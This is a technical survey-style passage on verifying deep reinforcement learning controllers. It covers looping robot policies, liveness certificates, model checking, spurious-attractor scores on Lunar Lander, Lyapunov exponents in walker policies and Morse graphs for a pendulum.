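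and the robot gets an extra +1 for reaching the target or −1 for a collision. Turning in place leaves the distance unchanged, so each turn earns exactly −0.001. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Amir and colleagues used, turning forever is worth −0.001/(1 − 0.99), or −0.1.

Reaching the target earns more than turning forever, however long it takes. Leaving aside the reward for progress, a robot that arrives after T steps gets −0.1 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ) for the steps and 0.99ᵀ for the target. The sum is −0.1 + 1.1 × 0.99ᵀ, which is always more than the −0.1 for turning forever. The reward for progress adds to this on any route that never takes the robot farther from the target than it was at the start. So if a safe route exists, a robot that turns forever gets less reward than it could. Its policy has generalised badly, as the clothing classifier did when it repeated a wrong label.

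The penalty for turning forever is a tenth of the penalty for an immediate collision, so turning can be the better choice when a crash is likely. Suppose an attempt to reach the target ends after T steps, in a collision with probability p and at the target otherwise. The attempt is worth −0.1 + 0.99ᵀ × (1.1 − 2p), which is better than turning in place whenever p is below 55%. A network that overestimates the danger in unfamiliar surroundings could therefore settle on turning when it would do better to try for the target.

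The small penalty also only weakly discourages the habit during training. An unnecessary left-right pair loses 0.002 points, while reaching the target earns 1. Corsi and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Amir's, used the same reward and counted about 13 back-and-forth turns per episode in ordinary PPO policies. If each wastes two steps, the total penalty is about 0.026 points. These robots usually escaped the back-and-forth turning, probably because PPO picks actions at random during training, according to learned probabilities.

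### How much a SAT answer proves

A SAT answer means that at least one set of readings triggers the loop. The sliding window guarantees that the two readings are consistent with each other, but the distances could describe an arrangement of walls that the robot will never meet in a real room. The readings also don't show whether a route to the target exists. If walls enclose the robot on all sides, turning on the spot is no worse than anything else it could do without crashing.

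The readings are rarely a single isolated point, though. A network's scores change continuously with its inputs, so if one action clearly scores highest, it also scores highest for slightly different readings. The size of that neighbourhood matters a great deal in practice. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar measure, called a violation metric: the share of an input region in which the policy breaks a given rule. Exact values take too long to compute during training, so the paper estimates the share by sampling readings from the region and uses the estimate as a penalty. A similar metric for loops would distinguish a policy that alternates in one reading in a billion from one that does so in one in a hundred. It would still give every reading equal weight, including those that never occur.

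The loops are also not attractors in the strict sense, because a robot one centimetre to the side of a looping robot may loop in its own place without the two ever coming closer together. The spot is a trap because the robot can drive into it and then never drives out.

The method covers only loops in which the robot stays in place. While it turns on the spot, all but one of its next readings are already known. Once it drives forward, all seven distances can change in ways that depend on the shape of the room, so the method would miss a robot that endlessly circles a pillar. To find such a loop, the verifier would need a model of the room as well as the policy.

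The proofs apply to a deterministic version of each policy. Reinforce and PPO learn probabilities for the three actions, but in this version the robot always takes the most probable one. If it instead sampled actions from those probabilities, and drove forward 2% of the time, it would leave the spot after 50 steps on average. Wheel slip and sensor noise might also free it, although the trials on the physical robot suggest they don't always.

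### Training the habit away

Corsi and colleagues tried to remove the loops during training, using rules written in a form that an engineer can read. After turning left or right, the robot must move forward before it turns the other way. It may not turn more than 180° in one direction, or turn at all when the target lies straight ahead and the way is clear. Each violation adds to a cost, and training has to keep the cost below a threshold while it maximises reward.

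An algorithm that concentrates on the cost can produce a robot that obeys every rule but never reaches its goal. The researchers therefore counted the costs only once the robot had succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes, and capped their weight at half of the total. With all three rules, the success rate levelled off at about 95%, compared with 87% for ordinary PPO, and the unwanted turns almost disappeared from the training episodes.

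The verification results were less reassuring. The researchers checked 60 policies of each kind, all with a success rate above 85%, and allowed up to 36 hours per query.

| Rule | Training | Violation found | Proved to hold | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turns | ordinary | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No back-and-forth turns | with rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No turns above 180° | ordinary | 51 | 0 | 9 |
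| No turns above 180° | with rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |

More than a third of the policies trained with the rules can still alternate in some situations, even though they hardly ever did so in training. But a policy that obeys both rules for every reading cannot loop in place, because it can't reverse a turn or keep turning the same way, so it has to drive forward after at most seven turns. Of the 60 policies, 38 were proven to obey one rule and 41 the other, so at least 19 must obey both.

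### From loops to liveness

A robot that never loops in place may still never arrive. The full requirement, that it eventually reaches the target, is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens, while a safety property requires that something bad never happens. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) points out that a finite run ending in a crash is enough to refute safety, but only an infinite run without success refutes liveness. A loop is valuable evidence because it describes an infinite run in a few steps.

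To prove liveness, a verifier has to exclude every kind of endless failure. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) does this with k-induction. A run that fails forever contains k unsuccessful states in a row for every k, so if the verifier proves that no such sequence exists for some k, every run must succeed. But k has to be larger than the longest route a working policy needs, and the query contains a copy of the network for every step.

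Mandal and colleagues ran into this limit with a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another while staying under a maximum speed. Every network they tried needed at least 50 steps on average to dock. Their controller has two layers of 20 neurons, so 50 copies would contain 2,000 neurons. The spacecraft also tends to approach in spirals, which makes induction difficult.

They avoided the copies by training a second network, called a certificate, that assigns a number V to every state. It has to meet three conditions:

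- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α, a number greater than β, in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal with V at most β, the next step lowers V by at least a fixed amount ε.

V can never rise from β to α, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. V has a lower limit, so it can't fall forever, and the spacecraft must reach the goal. No loop can satisfy the third condition. In the corridor from the first section, V would have to fall from cell 1 to cell 2 and fall again on the way back, so cell 1 would need a value lower than its own. The verifier needs to check only one step at a time, however long the journey is.

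The researchers alternate between training the controller and certificate together and running a verifier that looks for a state that breaks a condition. When the verifier finds one, training resumes with extra examples from around that state. In its basic form, this method produced only one proof within the 12-hour limit, for the smallest starting area. Fixing V in advance in the goal and unsafe regions extended the proofs to starting positions up to 3 metres from the centre along each axis. A chain of five controllers, each steering the spacecraft into the area where the next one already has a proof, extended them to 11 metres in about 5.7 hours.

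The guarantee rules out traps but still permits very slow runs. Mandal and colleagues set β to 1 and ε to one ten-millionth. If V stays above zero outside the goal, the proof allows up to ten million steps for a manoeuvre that usually takes about 50.

### Proofs for policies that already exist

In the spacecraft study, the controller was changed until a proof succeeded. Certifying an already trained policy is harder. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with systems under random disturbance, says that existing deep policies often fail certification, and that developers then retrain them and try again without clear guidance on what to improve.

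One reason is that a good policy doesn't always make steady progress. A weak motor can swing a pendulum upright only by first swinging it back and forth, so any simple measure of progress goes up as well as down. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) therefore lets the measure rise for a few steps, as long as its weighted average over the next M steps is lower than its current value. It builds the measure from the estimate of future reward that training has already produced, plus a learned correction.

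For finished policies, this condition held in all 10,000 randomly chosen states of the pendulum and in all one million states tested on a similar task with a pole on a cart. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because 10,000 successes without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with failures in up to 0.03% of states. Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs only when they trained the controller and the certificate together. For the pendulum, the region covered by the proof more than doubled when M went from 1 to 3. The largest system they verified was a simulated drone with six state variables, and they say humanoid robots and dexterous hands are still out of reach.

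Such a region lies wholly inside the basin of attraction of the goal, so it contains no spurious attractor, though one may lie just outside it. These regions have grown quickly, with *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reporting volumes 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The systems tested have grown less, and the experiments in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) use a pendulum and a vehicle that follows a path. That paper uses networks that meet some of the conditions by design, which leaves less to verify, and then enlarges the region without retraining. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends certificates to groups of robots that must reach their goals without colliding,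 but leaves trials on real hardware to future work.

### Computing the chance of success

If the world has finitely many states and a written set of rules, a model checker can calculate the probability that a policy ever reaches its goal. It begins at the starting state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that can follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The calculation leaves out states that the policy never reaches, which also answers the main objection to the loop queries.

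In the noisy corridor, for example, three equations give the robot's chance of ever reaching cell 4 without any simulation. The robot moves opposite to the prescribed direction 10% of the time, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are its chances from cells 1, 2 and 3. A slip in cell 1 sends it into the pit, so p₁ = 0.9p₂. A slip in cell 3 takes it to cell 4, so p₃ = 0.9p₂ + 0.1. From cell 2 it usually goes to cell 1 and sometimes to cell 3, so p₂ = 0.9p₁ + 0.1p₃. The solution is p₂ = 0.1, the 10% chance of reaching cell 4 given earlier.

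*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) shows how far the probability that a policy meets a requirement can differ from its ordinary accuracy. Gross had language models write the weights of small policy networks without training. In one task, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger when it had fewer than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met this requirement with probability 0. A single wrong action can have that effect if every run passes through the state where it occurs. In a version without the fuel rule, a network that chose optimally in only 39% of states completed both jobs with probability 1, because its errors were in states that didn't affect the outcome.

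Six networks that always completed two jobs were then tested on a third, with their weights unchanged. Four always completed it, and two never did. Those two went wrong in states that come after the second job, where the original task had already ended.

*COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same kind of model checking to policies for maintaining several bridges, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needs an explicit model of the environment, and the largest model in Gross's experiments had 16,496 states. A Turtlebot's distance readings are continuous, so its states can't be listed unless somebody divides the readings into coarse steps, and a proof about the coarse version may not hold for the robot.

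Most of these methods also assume a policy without memory. A robot that remembered its last few turns could detect that it was alternating, but a verifier would then have to cover every possible memory state as well as every sensor reading. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that earlier methods cannot effectively verify such policies because they either require full knowledge of the environment or become unmanageable as the memory grows.

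## The lunar lander drawn away from its landing pad

A developer who can't prove that a policy reaches its goal can still run it from many starting states and see where the runs go. Nasir and Zenati did this with several trained policies, including one that controls a simulated spacecraft in *Lunar Lander*, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. They concluded that two spurious attractors dominate this policy's behaviour and draw the craft into looping paths away from the landing pad. They called the policy "demonstrably unsafe".

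The craft's state consists of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rotation rate, and one per leg for whether it touches the ground. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation describes a reward that grows as the craft gets closer to the pad, slower and more upright. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. A craft that circles or hovers is in a trap rather than a dead end, such as a crash, because its fuel is unlimited and it could still land.

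### How fast neighbouring runs separate

Nasir and Zenati's method starts by comparing runs that begin almost together. Let Φ(s) be the state that a run from s reaches after T steps. This function, the flow map, is the closed-loop dynamics applied T times. If two starting states lie a distance h apart and their runs are a distance d apart after T steps, the average exponential rate of separation is

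σ = (1/T) × ln(d/h)

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent σ is positive when the runs move apart and negative when they come together. With σ = 0.1, the gap between them grows by about 10.5% per step and 148-fold over 50 steps.

In a space with several dimensions, the gap may grow in one direction and shrink in another, so the exponent uses the direction that stretches most. On a two-dimensional grid, the calculation needs three runs, one each from s, a horizontal neighbour and a vertical neighbour. Subtracting the first run's end point from the other two and dividing by h gives the columns of a 2 × 2 matrix J, which approximates the derivative of the flow map by finite differences. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, then √λ is the largest factor by which J stretches any small offset, and the exponent is (1/T) × ln √λ.

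The corridor from the first section has only one dimension, so its calculation is short. With T = 10, it gives the following values.

| Starting cell | Cell after 10 steps | Gap to the run that started one cell to the right | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | undefined |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | undefined |

The peak at cell 3 marks the boundary between the two basins, because the run from cell 3 ends in the loop and the run from cell 4 ends at the dock. The gap can't grow beyond the length of the corridor, so a longer horizon makes the peak lower. At T = 100, the peak is only 0.016.

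The runs from cells 4 and 5 merge completely, so the distance between them becomes zero, which has no logarithm. Nasir and Zenati's algorithm leaves the exponent at 0 in such cases. It would therefore give 0 both for the cells in the loop and for those that lead to the dock. The exponent shows where a boundary lies but not which side of it contains the goal.

In two dimensions, high exponents line up in ridges, which researchers call Lagrangian coherent structures. The idea comes from the study of fluids, where such ridges act as barriers between parts of a current. *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Krishna, Brunton and Song, 2023) had already extended the idea to vehicles that steer themselves. Its simulated vehicles crossed two swirling currents whose top speed was about three times what a vehicle could add in either direction.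 Groups of vehicles that started close together but on opposite sides of a ridge took very different paths. Ridges also appeared where the policy abruptly changed direction, and they could enclose and trap a group of vehicles.

### Counting where runs end up

Running the dynamics backwards would reveal attractors, but this is rarely possible with a learned policy because several states can lead to the same one. In the corridor, cells 4, 5 and 6 all lead to the dock. Nasir and Zenati instead start many runs at random, stop them after T steps and count how many end in each cell. The histogram should have a single large peak at the goal.

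The aggregated spurious attractor strength (ASAS) summarises these counts in one score. It is the sum of the peak counts outside the goal, divided by the highest count in any goal cell. A peak is a cell with a higher count than its neighbours, and the sum excludes peaks below a chosen fraction of the highest goal count.

Suppose that, of 1,000 runs, 400 end in the goal cell, 150 and 100 end at two other peaks, and the other 350 are scattered too thinly to form another peak. ASAS is then (150 + 100)/400, or 0.625.

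A peak may only be a spot that many runs pass through on their way to the goal. A second score, the temporally-aware version (TASAS), tests for this by starting new runs from each peak and giving them more time. It multiplies each peak's count by the share of new runs that still fail to reach the goal. If every new run from the cell with a count of 150 reaches the goal and none from the cell with a count of 100 does, TASAS is (150 × 0 + 100 × 1)/400, or 0.25.

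Neither score uses the Lyapunov exponent, so the evidence for traps comes entirely from counting. The 350 scattered runs in the example don't affect either score, though they make up more than a third of the total. The size of the goal region also matters, because only the busiest goal cell counts. If the 400 successful runs were spread evenly over four goal cells, the goal's count would be 100, and the same two peaks would raise ASAS to at least 2.5. The scores are therefore more useful for following one policy through training than for comparing tasks.

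### What the scores found

Nasir and Zenati first followed DQN agents through training in three small grid worlds. The hardest has a U-shaped obstacle, which traps an agent that always heads straight for the goal.

| Training episodes | TASAS | ASAS | Average exponent beside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5876 | 82.5876 | 0.0101 |
| 150 | 1.2938 | 1.2938 | 0.0955 |
| 750 | 1.9835 | 1.9835 | 0.0911 |
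| 1,200 | 0.0727 | 1.2258 | 0.0911 |

Up to episode 750, the two scores were identical, so no new run from any of the counted peaks reached the goal. By episode 1,200, ASAS was still above 1 but TASAS had fallen to 0.0727. Runs now passed through most of the peaks on the way to the goal. ASAS alone would have made this policy look nearly as bad as the one at episode 150.

Nasir and Zenati take the low score to mean that the grid no longer contains any lasting traps. But by their definition, a TASAS above zero confirms at least one. The policy and the grid are deterministic, so all new runs from one cell follow the same path, and either all reach the goal or none do. A score of 0.0727 therefore requires at least one peak from which no run reached the goal in the time allowed. The other two grids ended with nearly equal scores, 0.0544 and 0.0550, but the paper describes the first as free of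 persistent traps and the second as having a minor one.

They then applied the method to policies that other people had trained for three standard control problems. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In pendulum, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Both policies scored 0 on ASAS and TASAS, which means no peak outside the goal reached the threshold, though smaller traps could still exist.

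The *Lunar Lander* policy scored 3.9038 on both. The peaks away from the pad held almost four times as many runs as the goal cell with the most runs, and no new run started from those peaks reached the pad.

### What the lander result rests on

That is a striking result, but it covers a very small part of the state space. If each of the six continuous variables took 20 values, the full space would have 256 million cells, counting the four combinations of leg contact. Nasir and Zenati varied only the horizontal and vertical position and set the other six numbers to zero. At the same resolution, such a slice has 400 cells, or one in 640,000. (The next section describes maps that cover a whole state space.)

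Every run in the slice starts with the craft upright and motionless. According to Gymnasium, the ordinary task starts it at the top centre of the screen with a random push. Normal episodes therefore never begin from most positions in the slice, and the policy may have had little practice at hovering low and far to one side. The policy could fail from there and still land nearly every time in normal use. Nasir and Zenati present their method as a way to find flaws that reward alone would not reveal, but they give neither the average reward nor the landing rate of this policy.

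The histogram adds another uncertainty because it shows where the craft are after T steps, not where they end up. Its cells record only position, so a craft passing through a cell counts the same as one hovering there. TASAS is meant to distinguish the two, but each new run also needs a velocity and a tilt, which the cell doesn't record. A craft restarted from rest may behave quite differently from one that arrived at speed.

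Even a lasting peak doesn't necessarily mean that the craft is looping. It can also crash, or come to rest beside the pad, which ends the episode. Either outcome raises TASAS as much as endless circling does, because the craft never reaches the pad. The paper describes looping paths but doesn't report how many runs circled, crashed or landed in the wrong place.

The simulator may also have affected the exponents. Nasir and Zenati used version 2 of the problem, and Gymnasium lists a fix for non-deterministic behaviour among the changes in version 3. The exponent measures how neighbouring runs separate, so any random difference between them looks like real separation. This may partly explain why the lander's map of exponents was noisy. Nasir and Zenati interpreted the noise as a lack of protective barriers.

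No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. Running the same policy from ordinary starting states, recording how each landing ends, and then trying slices with other speeds and tilts would be a useful replication and take little effort. The existing result is good evidence that the policy often fails from a motionless start, but it doesn't show how often ordinary landings fail.

### Two readings of a high exponent

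Nasir and Zenati also use the exponent as a measure of safety. They average it over all cells next to an obstacle and take a high average to mean that the agent has learned to keep away. Yet they also prove a bound in which a high exponent is a weakness. If σ_max is the highest exponent in a convex region, two runs that start there satisfy

gap after T steps ≤ e^(σ_max × T) × initial gap

A region with a low exponent therefore guarantees that small disturbances stay small, while a region with a high exponent guarantees very little.

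Both readings have some basis. Beside an obstacle, the exponent can be high because one run passes on the left and its neighbour on the right, which is harmless, or because one run gets past and the other crashes. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the paper's own results show the problem. In the grid with scattered blocks, the average was 0.0845 for the untrained agent and 0.0807 for the fully trained one, although hardly any of the untrained agent's runs reached the goal. In the U-shaped grid, this supposed measure of safety was 0.0911 at both episode 750 and episode 1,200, although nearly all of the trapping disappeared between them, with TASAS falling from 1.9835 to 0.0727.

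A ridge can also stand between an agent and its goal. In *Learning to traverse convective flows at moderate to high Rayleigh numbers*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a tiny self-propelled particle that must travel sideways through a fluid heated from below. At moderate heating, large rolls of circulating fluid divide the space, and the particle needs extra thrust to get from one to the next, so the success rate rises abruptly once the maximum thrust is high enough. At stronger heating, the barriers break up and temporary paths open, so the rise is more gradual. The learned policy tends to cross the repelling ridges, whereas a safe policy in Nasir and Zenati's grids should stay behind them.

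For the pendulum, Nasir and Zenati turned their bound into a certificate. They took a circle of radius 1.6 around the upright position and found a maximum exponent of 0.7158 over 20 steps. The bound allows a gap to grow by a factor of e^14.3, or about 1.65 million, so the initial disturbance must be smaller than 3 × 10⁻⁸ to keep the final gap below 0.05. If the whole disturbance is in the angle, that is about two millionths of a degree, far less than the error of any ordinary sensor.

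A larger disturbance would not necessarily knock the pendulum over, because the bound describes the worst case. Nasir and Zenati report that all runs converge to the upright position. Runs that have converged are close together, so an exponent as high as 0.7158 suggests that some had not yet converged after 20 steps. The certificate is weaker than a formal proof because the bound requires the highest exponent anywhere in the circle, and the calculation finds only the highest among the sampled points.

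### Walkers that magnify tiny differences

A year earlier, Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had measured sensitivity in a wider range of trained policies. They used the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the value that the rate of separation approaches as the initial gap shrinks and the runs lengthen. In the corridor, the exponent fell with longer runs because the gap couldn't keep growing. Young and Pugeault avoided this by resetting the gap to a small size every ten steps and averaging the growth between resets.

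They trained policies for seven simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, two tasks with a pole on a cart, three with a two-legged walker and one with a running "cheetah". For each task, they trained three policies with each of SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. They measured exponents from 20 starting states over 1,000 steps, with an initial gap of 0.0001. For comparison, they also tested a controller that never acted.

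They also computed one exponent for each dimension of the state and added them up. If the largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative, the system has a chaotic attractor, where neighbouring runs separate quickly but stay within a limited region. Although the system is deterministic, predicting its state far ahead requires knowing the starting state exactly.

On the point and cart tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so small disturbances died out. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaos. In one example, SAC controlled a walker in runs whose starting torso angles differed by no more than a thousandth of a degree. After about 50 steps the runs had clearly diverged, and their total rewards differed considerably.

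The two later attributed this to rewards that don't constrain the whole state. A walking reward may depend only on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so the policy isn't rewarded for returning the limbs to a particular position after a disturbance. The cart tasks reward keeping the system in one place, so every part of the state affects the reward.

To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault changed the training of Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on futures the model predicts. They had the model predict three futures from the same state and added the variance between them to the training loss, so the policy had to balance earning reward against keeping the futures close together.

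| Task | Exponent, ordinary | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, ordinary | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Balance pole | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Swing pole up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
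| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative in only one. For walking, the improvement is small in practice. The exponent fell from 0.1614 to 0.1405, so a gap of 0.0001 takes 66 steps to grow to 1 instead of 57. For standing, the same growth takes 141 steps instead of 55. When the researchers added noise to the policies' observations, the penalty improved performance in four of the six tasks they tested and made little difference in the other two.

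Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict a single run. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) measure this limit by the Lyapunov time, the inverse of the maximal Lyapunov exponent. It is about six steps for the ordinary walker. They point out that the long-run distribution of states can still be stable. A tester may therefore be able to estimate reliably how often a chaotic walker falls without being able to predict where it will be in 200 steps.

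### Why a stable policy can still be stuck

In Young and Pugeault's study, the controller that never acted had an exponent of exactly 0 in every task. By this measure it was more stable than any policy that could walk, but it earned far less reward.

A simple calculation shows why stability and success are separate. Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a goal at position 10, and one policy halves its distance to the goal at every step:

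x(k+1) = x(k) + ½ × (10 − x(k))

A faulty policy does the same with 4 in place of 10, so the robot comes to rest at position 4. Under either policy, the gap between two runs halves at every step, which gives an exponent of ln ½, or −0.693. The exponent depends on the distance between runs, not on the position of the goal. A trap that every nearby run falls into and none leaves therefore has a negative exponent and counts as stable.

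Krishna and colleagues give a formula that makes the same point in more dimensions. A small change in the starting state changes the squared final distance from the goal at the rate

2 × (final state − goal)ᵀ × J

where J is the derivative of the flow map, as before. Deep in a trap, the first factor is large and J is close to zero. After ten steps, the faulty robot is 6 units from its goal and J is 1/1,024. Moving its start by one unit changes the squared distance, which is 36, by only about 0.01. A tester who nudges the robot will see the same result every time, and might take this for robustness.

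A good policy can also have a negative exponent. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents with memory that solve the same maze or video game level repeatedly. After each success, the environment resets but the agent keeps its memory. Successful agents settled into a cycle of solving and resetting, and they soon returned to it when the researchers disturbed their memory or position. Their exponents clustered below zero, while those of untrained networks were positive. These are limit cycles, like the racing boat's circle, but the agent reaches the goal each time around.

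A positive exponent doesn't settle the matter either. Dreamer V3's ordinary walker was chaotic and still earned 948.6 out of a possible 1,000 points. Conversely, an agent can wander chaotically forever without getting anywhere. The logistic map, which Rudd-Jones and colleagues use as an example of chaos, shows this in one line:

s(k+1) = 4 × s(k) × (1 − s(k))

If s starts between 0 and 1, it stays there. For almost every start the exponent is ln 2, or +0.693, the same size as the faulty robot's but with the opposite sign. If the goal were at s = 2, the state would never reach it with either exponent. The loop in the corridor has an exponent of 0, so these examples show that a trap can have a negative, zero or positive exponent.

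### Training for stability

The distinction becomes a practical problem when developers train directly for stability. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, take a finished policy, run it from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each, and keep the run with the highest reward as a reference. They then train the policy further with a new reward. At each step, the method finds the point of the reference run closest to the agent's current observation and makes the next point of that run the target. If the agent then ends up a distance d from the target, it receives

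1 / (1 + (17/3) × d²)

The new reward is 1 at the target and 0.15 at a distance of one unit. The original task reward is no longer used. Because the distance includes everything the agent observes, the new reward also constrains the limbs that the walking reward did not.

The results for a simulated humanoid that has to walk show how much depends on the starting policy.

| Policy | Maximal exponent | Reward |
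|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.1918 | 919.6 |
| SAC + GIFT | 0.0034 | 939.7 |
| PPO | 0.0117 | 27.6 |
| PPO + GIFT | 0.0048 | 3.7 |

With SAC, the exponent fell by a factor of 56 and the reward rose slightly. In the run that the paper illustrates, the original policy's unstable motion made the humanoid fall over, and the fine-tuned policy kept it upright. With PPO, the original policy could barely walk, so even its best run was probably a poor one to copy. Further training made the policy more stable but reduced its reward to almost nothing. PPO's reward for standing also fell, from 83.5 to 13.3.

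The paper's claim that GIFT lowers the exponent about tenfold without harming performance fits SAC much better than PPO. Across six walker and humanoid tasks, SAC's exponents fell by factors of 8 to 56. PPO's fell by factors of 1.3 to 3.2 in five tasks and rose in the sixth. Every exponent stayed slightly above zero. Young and Pugeault warn that the reference run may lie in a region that is unstable or hard to control. Confirming that the reference run succeeds at the task before training a policy to return to it is a simpler check, which the PPO results suggest.

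In *SALSA-RL*, Li and Maulik (2025) study a different kind of stability, namely how a policy's actions change from one step to the next, with *Lunar Lander* among their examples. They look for states where the actions could suddenly grow, and they state that they don't analyse the full loop of agent and environment. Their method can flag erratic control, but it would not flag a craft that circles with smooth, regular engine bursts.

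One way to connect stability with success is to measure the distance to the goal instead of the distance between neighbouring runs. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) studies policies that control rotation and position in two and three dimensions. It computes the spectral radius for 94 combinations of policy and system, 55 of them with an actuator error. Small errors eventually die out if the spectral radius is below 1, and the largest value was 0.873. This test covers only small errors, so the paper also learns Lyapunov functions, which measure progress as V did for the docking spacecraft. Learning them took between half an hour and five hours per system on two processor threads.

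## The pendulum and a map of every place it can end up

The lunar lander study counted where runs ended within one thin slice of the state space. A Morse graph covers the whole space and, under certain conditions, guarantees where runs from each part end up. Vieira and colleagues, whose eight-region example appeared in the first section, built such graphs for several robot controllers. Their running example is a pendulum that a motor has to hold upright.

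### From short runs to a graph

The method divides the state space into a grid of cells and runs the policy from every corner of every cell for a short, fixed time (one second for the pendulum). The points where a cell's corners land show roughly where its states go, but states inside the cell may land somewhere else.

A Lipschitz bound accounts for the states between a cell's corners. The bound is a number L such that two runs starting a distance h apart end at most L × h apart. If a cell's diagonal has length d, every state in the cell is within d/2 of some corner, so it lands within L × d/2 of where that corner lands. The method draws a ball of this radius around each corner's landing point, then adds an arrow from the cell to every cell that a ball touches.

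The robot from the previous section halves its distance to a goal at position 10 with every step, so L is ½. If the cells are one unit wide, the corners of the cell between 6 and 7 land at 8 and 8.5. The radius is ½ × ½ = 0.25, so the balls cover everything from 7.75 to 8.75. The cell gets arrows to 7–8 and 8–9, although every run from it lands between 8 and 8.5. The graph includes every arrow that a run can follow and may include some that no run follows.

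The next step merges cells that can reach each other into groups called strongly connected components. A run can stay forever only in one of these groups or in a single cell with an arrow to itself. These groups and single cells are the nodes of the Morse graph, and a node with no arrows leading out of it contains an attractor.

Six cells are enough to show the whole procedure.

| Cell | Arrows to | Where its runs end |
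|---|---|---|
| A | B | in C |
| B | C | in C |
| C | C | in C |
| D | C and E | in C or in the E–F cycle |
| E | F | in the E–F cycle |
| F | E | in the E–F cycle |

E and F lead to each other, so they merge into one node. C is also a node because it has an arrow to itself. Neither node has an arrow leading out, so there are two attractors. Cells A, B and C belong to the basin of the attractor at C, and E and F belong to the basin of the attractor they form. If the six cells lie side by side in order from A to F, the boundary between the basins must run through D, because the outcome changes between C and E. Dividing D into smaller cells would locate the boundary more precisely.

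Vieira and colleagues prove that if every path from a cell leads to the same attractor node, every state in the cell eventually enters that node's region. The proof requires L to be a true upper bound, but in practice they only have an estimate, so they suggest running the policy from more points inside each cell. The method also assumes that neighbouring states have neighbouring outcomes, which is false for a policy that switches abruptly between turning left and right, like the Turtlebot's.

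The graph locates traps that a Lyapunov exponent does not detect. For the faulty robot that stops at position 4, the cells 3–4 and 4–5 form a node with no way out, six units from the goal.

### What the pendulum's map showed

The pendulum's state is its angle and speed of rotation, and the grid had 65,536 cells. Vieira and colleagues mapped two controllers. One was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard formula that sets the torque in proportion to how far the state is from upright and at rest. The other was a neural network trained with SAC, using a reward of 1 near the goal and 0 everywhere else.

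For reference, they also ran each controller for five seconds from about 3.1 million starting states. LQR reached the goal from 38.63% of them and the learned policy from only 18.56%. Some of the remaining runs may have needed more time, but the map for LQR shows that many would have ended up elsewhere. It contains three attractors, and only one includes the upright position.

When the researchers raised the motor's torque limit from 0.637 to 0.724 and then 0.736, one attractor and an unstable resting point moved closer together until both disappeared. The pendulum's equation suggests why. Gravity exerts a torque of mGℓ × sin θ, where m is the mass, G the gravitational acceleration, ℓ the length and θ the angle from upright. If the motor's limit is below mGℓ, its full torque balances gravity at two angles on each side, one above the horizontal and one below. The lower balance point is stable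 because, if the pendulum sinks further, gravity's torque weakens and the motor lifts it back. As the limit rises, the two angles approach the horizontal, where they meet and vanish.

A controller that keeps pushing the same way at full torque would therefore stall at the lower angle. This is a trap rather than a dead end, because a different policy could probably still swing the pendulum up. A stronger motor removes the trap even if the policy stays the same.

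Three other methods estimated the basin of the upright position, each by finding a Lyapunov function, a measure of progress like the spacecraft's V. Two calculate it from the equations of motion and the controller, and the third, the Lyapunov Neural Network, learns it from simulated runs.

| Method | Share of basin found, LQR | Share of basin found, learned policy | Simulation steps, LQR | Simulation steps, learned policy |
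|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised equations | 69.91% | not applicable | none | not applicable |
| Sum-of-squares polynomials | 3.07% | not applicable | none | not applicable |
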